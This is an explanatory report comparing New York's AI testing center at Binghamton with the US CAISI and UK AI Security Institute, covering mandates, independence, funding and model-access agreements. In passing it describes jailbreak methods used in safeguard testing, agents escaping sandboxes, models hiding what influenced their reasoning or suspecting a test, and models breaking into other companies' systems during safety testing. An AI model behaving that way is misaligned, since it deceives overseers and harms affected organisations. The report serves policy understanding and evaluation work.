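# New York's AI testing center compared with national AI safety institutes

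## What New York announced and what a government testing center does

The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research (NYCAIRR) is a state-backed research center at Binghamton University, a campus of the State University of New York (SUNY). Governor Kathy Hochul launched it on 10 November 2026 to test advanced AI systems independently of the companies that make them. The center will also research AI safety and use AI to speed up scientific discovery, according to SUNY's launch release, *Governor Hochul Declares NY Will Lead the Nation in AI Science* (2026).

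Two national bodies have done this kind of testing for longer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, tests AI models and works on methods for measuring them. It began under the Biden administration as the US AI Safety Institute and got its present name in 2025. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests AI models, some of them before public release. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute.

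### From Empire AI to the November launch

The New York center grew out of a computing project. In January 2024 Hochul proposed Empire AI, a consortium that would build an AI computing center upstate for New York's research institutions. Route Fifty's *New York governor pledges to ‘shape the trajectory’ of AI development* (2024) put the proposed investment at $400 million. *New York launches Empire AI consortium* (2024) reported that the consortium went into the state budget that spring. SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches First Phase of Empire AI* (2024) carried her October announcement that research would start within weeks. Empire AI gave universities computing power, but it did not give anyone the job of checking AI companies' models.

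That job took shape during 2026. On 21 January Hochul announced a Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton, funded initially by the state and a gift from donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg who chairs Empire AI's board. SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026) described a mainly academic plan to do basic technical research into the safety, security and transparency of AI, and to produce tools, standards and trained people. Testing came up mostly in Secunda's remarks. Binghamton University's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Center for AI Responsibility and Research* then listed four "pillars" (safety and security, transparency, repeatable science, values alignment) and mentioned evaluation only as a benefit of making AI systems easier to explain. The university also told residents that it was not building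 a data center.

By November the emphasis had moved to testing, which Hochul's office put in the first line under the headline of its announcement. On the same day, the state opened a portal where large AI developers must register under the RAISE Act, its new AI safety law. Politico, quoted at length in Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026), reported that Hochul's office hopes the center's researchers will scrutinize the safety frameworks that companies have to submit. This probably explains much of the shift, since a state about to receive technical safety documents from AI companies needs someone who can judge their quality.

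In January SUNY and Binghamton promised an immediate national search for someone to run the center. Nearly ten months later it launched under two interim co-directors from private universities in New York City: Jeannette Wing, who oversees research at Columbia University, and Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech. The state still plans to recruit researchers nationally, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026).

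The center's inaugural summit was scheduled for 12 to 14 November, starting two days after the launch. Binghamton University's *Fall Summit* described an invitation-only meeting where university researchers and partners from government and industry would "lay the groundwork" for later collaboration. The university issued its account on 23 November, and Targeted News Service carried it under the title "AI conference gathers experts to sharpen focus for new research center". As the title suggests, the center was still refining its focus. Empire AI is at a similarly early stage with its permanent home. Hochul broke ground on the building on 19 November, and University at Buffalo's *Breaking ground on Empire AI’s permanent home* (2026) gives late summer 2028 as the expected opening.

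"Launch" here refers to the start of an organization. The official release and the news reports all describe testing as future work. Binghamton University's *Press Releases from the Center of AI Responsibility and Research* has four entries, two from the January announcement, one from the November launch and one on the summit, and none reports a test of a model.

### Whether New York is first

Officials and reporters have called the center a first in several different ways, and not all of them survive a check.

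The January release made the weakest version of the claim, calling the center the "first-ever independent AI research center at any public university". The University of California, Berkeley, also a public university, has had a Center for Human-Compatible AI since 2016, which works on AI safety and started with philanthropic money. Binghamton University had also already announced an Institute for AI and Society, with the computer scientist Jeremy Blackburn as its director. The claim could be true only if "independent" rules out these earlier centers, and the release does not define the word. If it means independent of AI companies, Berkeley's center qualifies at least as well. If it means independent of a host university, Binghamton's new center does not qualify either. The center's own web page, Binghamton University's *New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, uses the more defensible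 description "one of the nation's first centers aimed at ethical AI research".

In November the official wording became a "first-of-its-kind statewide effort". That claim holds against California, the obvious rival. In September 2025 a California law set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research, but the state did not give CalCompute the task of testing companies' models. CalCompute is a later counterpart to Empire AI. The phrase "of its kind" is also vague enough that New York's claim would be hard to refute in any case.

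Some press reports went further. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) called it the first center of its kind in the country, without mentioning states. News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026) was more careful in its text, attributing "the nation's first statewide AI research institute" to Hochul. Slashdot's headline, which follows Politico's story, used the phrase "first state AI testing program". Spangler's (2026) *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*, in Newsday, said only that the state would open its own testing facility. Shanklin's (2026) *New York Will Independently Test AI Models*, in Engadget, did not call the center a first in its headline or summary.

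The Politico and Slashdot version is the most accurate, though it needs a small correction. New York appears to be the first US state to set up a program for testing the most capable AI models independently of their developers, but it is not the first government in the country to do so. CAISI, a federal body, already runs such tests. Hochul said at the launch that New York is leading "while the federal government fails to act", which is easier to defend as a complaint about regulation than as a statement about testing. New York's claim to be first also covers only having a program, not having results.

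### Models and the two main kinds of test

The systems in question are mostly large general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT series or Anthropic's Claude. Each consists of a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer adjusts in training until the model produces useful text, computer code or actions. A **frontier model** is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so a model that was at the frontier two years ago may be unremarkable now. Legislators need a fixed threshold, so they tend to use the amount of computation that went into training. California's 2025 law sets the threshold at more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Computation is only a rough measure of ability, because training methods improve and a newer model below the threshold can outperform an older one above it.

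An **open-weight model** is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its models this way. A testing laboratory can run such a model on its own computers for as long as it likes, examine its internal workings, and retrain it to stop refusing requests, all without asking the developer. A closed model stays on the company's servers, so testers send it text and get text back. The company can see this traffic, update the model halfway through a study, or close the tester's account.

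A **capability evaluation** measures what a model can do at its best. To test hacking, for example, a tester might place the model in an isolated computer network, give it a human attacker's tools, hide a file that it can reach only by breaking in, and count how many times it gets the file in fifty runs. A success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure is harder to interpret, because a better prompt, better tools or more time might have changed the outcome. Testers call the work of getting a model's best performance elicitation, and the quality of a capability result depends on how well they do it.

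A **safeguard evaluation** measures how well a model's protections against misuse work. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and watch accounts for suspicious use. The tester tries to get a forbidden answer as an attacker would, by disguising the request, splitting it into harmless-looking pieces, or searching automatically for wordings that get through. A simple pass rate can mislead because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tries 200 times has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>) of getting through at least once. It is more useful to measure how much time and skill a break-in takes, and whether one trick works on every question.

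Testers have to separate capability evaluations from safeguard evaluations, because safeguards can hide what a model is able to do. If a model refuses to answer a question about making a pathogen, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have answered. Developers sometimes address this by giving testers access to a version that does not refuse. The New York plans include both kinds of evaluation, at least in outline. According to CBS News, the center's questions include whether AI systems can produce dangerous results, which is a matter of capability, and whether people can manipulate them, which is largely a matter of safeguards.

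Capability and safeguard evaluations don't fully cover some of the risks that worry the center's leaders. In the Politico interview, Wing spoke of "swarms of autonomous agents", by which she meant groups of AI programs that act on their own and interact. She asked how you can "first detect that they're going to do harm" and then prevent it. A capability evaluation can show that such agents are able to do damage, and a safeguard evaluation can show whether a malicious user could direct them to do it. Wing thinks new techniques are needed to find out whether they would end up doing damage without anyone asking them to.

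### Why test what the makers have already tested

AI companies run both kinds of evaluation themselves and publish many of the results. Hochul justifies a second set of tests by saying the stakes are "too high to simply take AI companies at their word". This concern applies even if the companies are honest. A company that wants to release a model chooses which tests to run, how hard to push, when to stop and what to report, all with a launch date in view. Capability evaluations are especially vulnerable because a half-hearted attempt to elicit a capability produces a low score, which makes the model look safe.

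An outside body can also put every model through the same procedure, so that the results can be compared. Two companies may each report a figure for hacking ability but use different tasks, tools and numbers of attempts. Secunda argued at the launch that the center can "give public officials evidence they can use". An official can check a company's safety framework for gaps and contradictions, but finding out whether the model behaves as described takes someone who can run it.

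An outside tester with a few weeks and an ordinary customer account may well run a worse test than the developer did. Developers know their models best, and they have unreleased versions, the training records, far more computing power and staff who do little else. If a public body runs a weaker test and announces that it found nothing alarming, people will give the finding more weight than it deserves. This is a reasonable objection to outside testing, but it applies only to reassuring results. When a poorly equipped tester gets a model to do something dangerous, the danger is real, however limited the access was. An outside body can avoid most of the trouble by publishing what access it had and how hard it tried, and by not certifying models as safe.

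At Binghamton, "independent" means independent of the companies whose models the center will test. The center is closely tied to the state, since SUNY says the co-directors are assembling their researchers "at the Governor's direction". It will also work with industry partners on projects that fit its mission, according to the university's answers to common questions. These ties don't disqualify it, since government bodies test cars and medicines under similar arrangements. Access to models is a harder problem. Unless a law says otherwise, an outside tester can use a closed model only on the developer's terms, and can test a version without safeguards only if the developer agrees to provide one. Even a center whose funding and conclusions are independent of AI companies may still need their consent for its most informative tests.

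## Mandates: who sets the task and who can use the results

Executives, rather than legislatures, set up all three testing bodies. Governor Hochul announced the New York center, the US Commerce Department opened what is now CAISI, and the British government formed UK AISI inside a ministry. An executive can create an organization in weeks, while a legislature might take years, but a later executive can rewrite its instructions without a vote. None of the three is a regulator or can stop a company from releasing a model. Their influence depends on what officials have told them to look for and on who has to act on their findings.

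### The New York center's official task

The New York center appears to have no founding statute. SUNY's January release cites no law or executive order, and neither the release nor the university's FAQ contains a charter, a list of duties or a rule about who may give the center orders.

The center is part of Binghamton University, so SUNY's board of trustees oversees it. The governor appoints 15 of the board's 18 members, with the consent of the state senate. In practice she has a closer connection to the center, since the co-directors are gathering researchers at her direction.

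Under the November announcement, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University*, the center will evaluate the safety, security and operation of the most advanced models, and develop tools, measurements and standards for assessing them. It will also apply AI to fields such as medicine and infrastructure, train researchers, and supply objective evidence for policy decisions. The state plans to recruit people who work on the mathematical foundations and limits of AI, formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification), and complex autonomous systems. Other recruits will work on hardware security and privacy, how models work and how to align them with intended goals, and AI for science and biosecurity.

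This table puts each of Binghamton University's four earlier pillars next to the closest part of the November plan.

| Binghamton's earlier pillar | Closest part of the November plan |
|---|---|
| Safety and security: research to make AI systems behave as intended and to prevent misuse | Independent evaluation of the most advanced models; formal verification; autonomous systems; hardware security and privacy |
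| Transparency and interpretability: explaining to the public how AI systems reach decisions | Understanding how models work |
| Repeatable science: standards, shared datasets and good practice for using AI in research | Using AI for scientific discovery, in medicine and other fields |
| Values alignment: keeping AI systems within ethical guidelines, with safeguards and fail-safes | Aligning models' behavior with intended goals |
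| None | Mathematical foundations and limits of AI; biosecurity; evidence for policy decisions |

The November plan keeps most of the old subjects in some form but uses less ethical language. "Intended goals" is a narrower standard than "ethical guidelines", because a model can do exactly what its developer wanted and still do something wrong. It is also easier to test, since a researcher can compare a model's behavior with what the developer wrote down. The scientific pillar has changed more. It used to be about making AI-assisted research trustworthy, and it now puts more weight on making discoveries.

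The biggest change is that the November plan starts with the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The university illustrated its earlier plans with faculty projects on cyberbullying, clickbait, service robots for visually impaired people and the detection of AI-generated content. Little of that work requires access to those models.

The research plan has changed less than the publicity, though. The recruiting areas are mostly established academic fields, and none of them is model evaluation as such. Hell Gate's *Can New York Rein in AI and Profit From It, Too?* (2026) reports two examples of future work given by Morrisett, one of the interim co-directors. The center would develop ways to keep AI agents from escaping their sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers run them, and work out how best to evaluate the guardrails that AI companies use. Both are research into methods.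 The center's page, Binghamton University's *AI Responsibility and Research*, lists its main focus as technical innovation in safety and security, recruitment, and close ties to Empire AI, and does not mention testing companies' models. On this evidence, the center will probably spend more time studying how to test models than testing each major release.

### The working link with DIGIT

New York's AI law gives oversight to a separate office. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, the plan was for an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. According to *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025), it would evaluate large AI developers, monitor their compliance and publish an annual report. By February Hochul had also announced DIGIT, which *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (National Law Review, 2026) described as a new office to oversee and enforce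 the state's AI and digital technology laws. DIGIT opened the registration portal for developers in November. The state has only just begun to staff this work. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the office's first full-time hire in late September, a little over three months before the law takes effect.

*New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* says the center will work with DIGIT "at the state's request", which leaves it to the state to initiate that work. This wording doesn't give the center a standing right to see what companies send to DIGIT or require DIGIT to consult the center before acting. It doesn't specify whether the center may refuse a request.

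Reports differ on how certain the joint work is. The Politico story on Slashdot reported only a hope that the center's researchers would scrutinize companies' safety frameworks, while Hell Gate reported a day later that they will. Politico's more cautious version better fits an arrangement that depends on requests. This scrutiny could start sooner than the rest of the center's work because the law requires large developers to publish their frameworks from January. A researcher can then check, without access to the model, whether a company has said which tests it runs, what results would concern it and what it would do next.

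The request could become more demanding if the law becomes stricter. A proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would give regulators more authority to scrutinize how companies develop models and would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Hochul told reporters at the launch that she would set out further proposals of her own within weeks, News 12 reported. The center's work on measurements and standards could supply the agreed methods that auditors need. If the center also carried out audits, it would apply its own standards to companies on the state's behalf, which is much closer to regulation than anything Hochul has announced.

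### CAISI and its changing orders

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. The order directed NIST to develop guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI, especially for capabilities that could cause harm in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. The department put the institute inside NIST to help with that work, and the institute's early remit also covered risks to public safety and individual rights. In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum that made the institute the government's main contact for companies willing to submit models for testing. The memorandum also directed the institute to try to test at least two frontier models before release.

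Donald Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025. The institute lost its original instructions but stayed open because NIST has general authority to do research on measurement and standards. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. In March NIST sent the institute's outside research partners new terms. It dropped AI safety and AI fairness from the list of goals and asked the partners to help reduce "ideological bias".

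On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. His instructions kept much of the testing but no longer listed individual rights. He told CAISI to make voluntary agreements with AI companies and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, giving priority to cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

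Lutnick also added work that has more to do with competition than with safety. CAISI has to compare American models with those of foreign adversaries and check the foreign ones for backdoors and covert foreign influence. It also has to represent American interests abroad against regulation that the administration considers burdensome. In its AI Action Plan, published that July, the White House asked CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. CAISI therefore tests American companies' products and also has instructions to defend their industry.

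CAISI answers to the director of NIST, and through NIST to the commerce secretary, who serves at the president's pleasure. Members of both houses of Congress introduced bills in 2024 to establish the institute in law, but none passed before that Congress ended. A statute would have defined the institute's purpose, which a commerce secretary could have interpreted but not discarded. Without one, Lutnick could change both the institute's name and its task with an announcement.

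### UK AISI inside a government department

The British government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose secretary of state answers for it in Parliament. Its staff are civil servants.

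The government's founding paper directed the institute to evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic research on AI safety, and share what it learned with other governments, companies and researchers. The tests would cover capabilities useful to attackers, effects on society, the security of the systems themselves and the possibility of people losing control of them. The paper also said that the institute would not be a regulator and would not use its evaluations to declare any system safe.

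Peter Kyle, science secretary in the Labour government elected in July 2024, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He directed it toward security risks such as AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and set up a team on criminal misuse jointly with the interior ministry. He also said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and much of it did not. It had tested AI models' hacking ability and knowledge of dangerous chemistry and biology from the start, and it continued to study loss of control after the renaming. The change narrowed its work on societal harms the most, because the new remit covered them mainly where they were also crimes or security threats.

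Labour had promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In November 2024 Kyle said that legislation would make the companies' voluntary testing commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers would fund but not run day to day. The government had not introduced that bill by the end of 2025, so UK AISI began 2026 as part of a department, with no legal powers or protections of its own.

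### What happens when a model does badly

When CAISI or UK AISI tests a model before release, it sends its findings to the developer, which is often the first outsider to see a worrying result. The developer can then fix the problem, add safeguards, delay the release or go ahead. The institute may also brief other parts of government, particularly the security agencies. It chooses what to publish, within the confidentiality terms it has agreed to. No rule obliges anyone to act on a bad score from either institute, whereas legislation gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose models.

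In an early joint test in 2024, the US and UK institutes examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The American testers tried publicly known tricks for getting around the model's built-in safeguards and found that most of them worked. Anthropic released the model in October. That was not necessarily reckless, since other companies' models had the same weakness at the time and the testers found no capability so dangerous that the weakness made release plainly wrong. But the decision was left to the company, and the institutes published their findings in November, about four weeks after the release.

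Governments can also use unfavorable results to discourage people from using a model. After evaluating DeepSeek's models, CAISI reported in September 2025 that they performed worse than American models and were much easier for attackers to manipulate. Lutnick used the findings to warn against relying on foreign AI. DeepSeek had no agreement with CAISI, so the report could only influence other people's decisions about whether to use DeepSeek's models. The result was politically convenient for an administration that wanted the world to buy American AI. That isn't evidence against the measurements, but a similar finding about a leading American model would be a better test of CAISI's independence.

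In New York, the likely readers of the test results are DIGIT, other state officials and, through academic publication, the public. The announcements do not say what DIGIT must do with a bad result. The RAISE Act requires developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, but a poor score in a university laboratory would probably not trigger that duty. DIGIT could question a company about the result, as far as its legal powers allow.

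New York could also use test results when it buys software. In January Hochul said the center's research should give people confidence in AI "particularly in public sector applications". A state agency choosing software for benefits offices or hospitals can turn down a product that does badly in a relevant test, without a new AI law. The agency only has to decide whether a model is good enough for a particular job, and can avoid the hardest question in safety testing, which is whether the model is too dangerous for anyone to have.

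### Independence from politicians

The changes of 2025 show how easily governments can redirect the national institutes. Within five months, the British and American governments had renamed their institutes and removed subjects from their agendas, and neither needed its legislature's approval. Both institutes kept their core tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks and weapons, and a government is entitled to decide what its own civil servants study. This is a good defense of government control over the choice of subjects, but a weaker one once testers have results, because staff who have watched their government drop one subject may hesitate to press an unwelcome finding about another.

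New York's center is open to similar pressure. Its host, Binghamton University, has put it in a temporary building while campaigning for more money from the governor for a permanent one. Under the January deal, the university had to rebrand itself to use the SUNY name and logo more consistently, "as part of the capital funding commitment", according to SUNY. A logo has no effect on research, but the condition shows that the state attaches requirements to its money and that the university accepts them.

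CAISI and the New York center probably face opposite pressures. CAISI's superiors want American companies to succeed, so a report that a popular American model is dangerous would cause them trouble. Hochul has built part of her program on the claim that AI companies need watching, and she is preparing further legislation. Evidence of danger would help her case, and a series of reassuring results would weaken it. Readers therefore have the most reason to check the methods behind CAISI's reassuring findings about American models and the New York center's alarming ones. Both bodies can address this concern by publishing their methods.

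Neither national institute has statutory protection against closure by its government, and the New York center is newer than both. A future governor who disliked the center could withdraw state support in a budget, though the private gift might keep part of it going.

### The donor and the companies

That gift makes the center somewhat less dependent on Albany but more dependent on its donors. According to Binghamton University, the $30 million pays for operations, including the center's leadership, faculty researchers and research activities, while the state's $25 million pays for the building and equipment. The people who evaluate AI models will therefore get much of their initial funding from donors led by Tom Secunda, whom the university's Fall Summit page also lists among the center's supporters for that event. Secunda chairs the board of Empire AI, which will supply the center's computing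 power, so he has a prominent role in both its funding and its computing.

Secunda, the center's main backer, publicly supports independent testing and has no obvious stake in how any frontier model performs. Bloomberg, the company he co-founded, built a language model for finance in 2023 but does not compete with OpenAI or Google in general-purpose models. SUNY calls him the "independent Chair" of Empire AI. The January release does not name the other donors in his group. Naming them would be easy and would let outsiders check whether any of them invest heavily in AI companies. The university has also not said whether donors may see results before publication or have a voice in appointments. An explicit statement ruling out both would be better evidence of independence than the word "independent" in a press release.

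Companies could also influence the center through its researchers. About 80 scientists will take part while staying at their home institutions, where many computer scientists receive company grants, consult for companies or have students who go on to work for them. Wing ran research laboratories at Microsoft before moving to Columbia in 2017. The national institutes have recruited from the industry too. Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024, had worked at OpenAI, and UK AISI hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as its research director. People who have helped build frontier models know where to look for their weaknesses, so excluding them would make the tests worse.

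Staff at the national institutes and professors testing for the center face different limits on outside financial interests. A criminal statute generally bars US federal employees from working on matters that affect their own financial interests, and British civil servants must declare such interests and follow their department's decision about them. Professors commonly keep outside consulting work, within limits set by their universities. In a network of 80 scientists, those limits will vary, and one university might object to a consulting contract that another allows. The center would need a common rule requiring anyone who tests a company's model to disclose publicly any money they receive from that company.

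### What academic freedom can protect

The best argument for New York's design is that its senior researchers will be professors. A tenured professor can publish embarrassing findings about a model or the governor's AI policy without losing their job, while a civil servant usually needs permission to publish. Spreading the work among public and private universities also helps, because no single president or trustee can silence all of them, and researchers at other universities in the network can repeat a disputed test.

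Tenure secures a professor's position but not their next grant, computing time or access to a company's model. Engineers, postdoctoral researchers and students also do much of the evaluation work, and they don't have tenure. Their contracts may depend on the center's money.

Private universities are also less insulated from politics than their legal status suggests. In 2025 Columbia agreed to pay the federal government more than $200 million to settle disputes that had led the Trump administration to freeze its research funding. Cornell, the parent of Cornell Tech, reached a settlement worth $60 million that November. The disputes concerned antisemitism, admissions and civil rights law, not AI. But the two universities employ the center's two interim co-directors, and the same administration opposes state regulation of AI. The center is meant to act where the federal government has not, yet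 it will rely on institutions that the government has already shown it can pressure.

Academic freedom also makes the center harder for the state to use. If DIGIT needs a model checked within three weeks, it cannot order a Columbia professor to drop a research project and do it. Professors get more credit for new findings than for running the same test on many models, although repeating the test makes the models comparable. Managers at CAISI and UK AISI can assign staff to test a model by its release date. The New York center could get closer to that by employing a small permanent testing team and giving its leaders, rather than DIGIT or the donors, the final say over what the team publishes.

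## Getting models to test by agreement with the companies

A permanent testing team at Binghamton would still depend on developers for access to closed models. CAISI and UK AISI get their deepest access through voluntary agreements with developers. No company appears to have publicly promised the New York center similar access.

### Levels of access

| Access | What a tester can conclude | What stays hidden |
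|---|---|---|
| Downloaded open weights | What the model can do, even after retraining to remove its refusals, and something of how it works inside | The training data, and any filters the maker adds on its own service |
| Public access | How the product treats an ordinary customer, and whether its protections hold against the attacks tried | Whatever the model knows but refuses to tell, and any unannounced changes to the model |
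| Higher limits or a research account | The same, with enough attempts to catch rare failures | The same, unless the company also relaxes the refusals |
| Pre-release access | Which problems the company could still fix before launch | Whether the version on sale matches the version tested |
| A safeguards-off version | What the model can do when it does not refuse | How well the real product's protections work, and any ability that poor elicitation missed |
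| The model's written reasoning | Clues to why it gave an answer, including signs that it suspected a test | Influences that the model does not write down |
| The weights of a closed model | What open weights would reveal, but for a model at the frontier | The training data, and the monitoring around the model |
| Models used only inside the company | What the newest systems can do before outsiders can use them | How the company's staff use them, unless it shares those records too |

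These levels of access run roughly from the easiest to obtain to the hardest. Harder-to-obtain access isn't always deeper, since anyone with enough hardware can examine the inside of a downloaded model more fully than a paying customer can examine a closed one. But open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones, so a laboratory that tests only downloaded models will tend to find a danger some time after it appears in closed models.

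Higher limits let testers make enough attempts to catch rare misbehavior. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who makes 100 attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. With 5,000 attempts, the chance of missing the problem falls below 1%.

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and companies often show customers only a summary of it. The full text can reveal that a model planned to deceive someone or guessed that it was in a test. If the text shows neither, that is weaker evidence that the model did neither, because a model can leave out what influenced its answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hints had changed the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

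Companies guard the weights of closed models because a thief who copied them would have the product. A company can have a model tested without sharing its weights by running the tester's software on its own machines and returning only the results. CAISI has a research agreement, according to NIST, with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops ways to study data and models without their owners handing them over.

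AI models can cause harm before they are released. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that by August 2026 Meta had become the third major developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing. An outside tester who sees only released products would have learned of these incidents from the companies.

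### What a refusal proves

Suppose a tester with public access to a closed model asks it how to make a nerve agent, wording the request 100 different ways, and the model refuses every time. If the prompts are treated as independent draws from one kind of attack, the tester can roughly estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. If each prompt had a 3% chance of working, 100 straight refusals would happen only about 5% of the time (0.97<sup>100</sup>), so the true rate for that kind of prompt is probably below 3%. A cleverer kind of attack might still work on the first try.

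The tester still doesn't know whether the model could have answered. The model may have learned the chemistry but not output it, or it may never have learned it, perhaps because the developer removed such material from the training data. The two cases look identical to a customer.

Testing a version without safeguards shows whether a model that refuses to explain how to make a chemical agent is able to do so. The tester asks again, and chemists grade the answers. If 40 out of 50 are correct in the details that matter, the model can explain how to make the agent and only the safeguards keep customers from getting that information, so even one reliable way around them would be serious. If the answers are confident but wrong, the refusal was probably withholding little useful information.

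These answers do not show how strong the real product's refusals are, so the tester needs both versions. Without an agreement, the New York center could test only a closed model's refusals.

### What CAISI's agreements provide

CAISI has announced agreements with five developers. The first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. They covered access to major new models before and after release. NIST also promised to work with the British institute to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

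On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and NIST announced that it had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to match Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding.

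NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* is the most detailed public account of what the companies provide. CAISI can evaluate models before and after release and do related research. Developers "frequently" give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. CAISI has therefore reached at least three of the levels beyond a customer's account. Testers learn less when safeguards are only reduced, however, because they can't measure a model's abilities on questions it still refuses.

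NIST's announcement does not specify how much notice companies must give before a release, which models they must submit, or how they can leave the agreements. The agreements are voluntary, and memoranda of understanding are normally statements of intent rather than enforceable contracts. In practice, a company can probably stop supplying models at any time if it accepts that this will displease the government.

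CAISI has also changed its name again. NIST now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here means AI in general and is the term Trump prefers.

### The 30-day federal review

In June 2026 Trump added a second voluntary arrangement that does not depend on CAISI's agreements. Under his executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), developers can give the federal government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models are covered.

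Thirty days is a maximum, so a company could offer three days and stay within the terms. The period also ends when selected partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) misses this distinction by describing the period as up to 30 days before public release. If a company never plans to share a model, there is no release date to count back from, although developers may still ask the government to assess models under development. Trump also ruled out using the order to create mandatory licensing.

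The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA lead this work, and the order gives NIST only a consulting role. CAISI may still do much of the testing, since Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* relayed reports that it would have a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards. Outsiders can't easily check because the framework, which the administration finished in August, was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Critics of the secrecy told Nolan that the administration might be quietly deciding which companies get a head start.

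On 29 September six companies signed another voluntary document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The list of signatories doesn't match CAISI's list of testing partners. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord without an announced CAISI agreement, while Microsoft has an agreement but did not sign.

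### What UK AISI gets, and how it lost access

Britain's arrangements began at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where leading companies agreed that governments could test their models before release. The government later signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025). The first two are broad deals about using AI in the economy and public services that include cooperation on security. The Google DeepMind memorandum is a research partnership with UK AISI itself.

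OpenAI gave UK AISI far more access than a customer gets when the institute tested the company's protections against biological misuse in 2025. According to OpenAI, the testers received versions of its models that did not refuse requests, unpublished details of the safeguards, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that the testers could look for weaknesses in the others.

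Institutes have not always received models before release. Google told *Time* that it gave UK AISI its Gemini 2.5 Pro model only after releasing it in March 2025. A more serious interruption came in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, cited Politico in attributing the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An official said that the administration wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners.

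Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI, offering it only to a set of American organizations. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 was the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit to UK AISI, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

The White House dropped its request within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters account of the change, which the Telegraph had reported on 11 October. American companies may again give UK AISI early access, but the account mentions no obligation to do so. For a couple of weeks, a foreign government's request alone had interrupted the work of what Bloomberg calls the world's best-funded government AI testing body. New York has a smaller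 budget and no diplomats, so its access is likely to be at least as fragile.

### Confidentiality and publication

A company that lends an unreleased model will want to keep it secret. Trump's June order sets requirements for federal access on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. CAISI's agreements support testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. These arrangements let a company show the government a model that it would not show a university, but they also mean fewer people can check the results.

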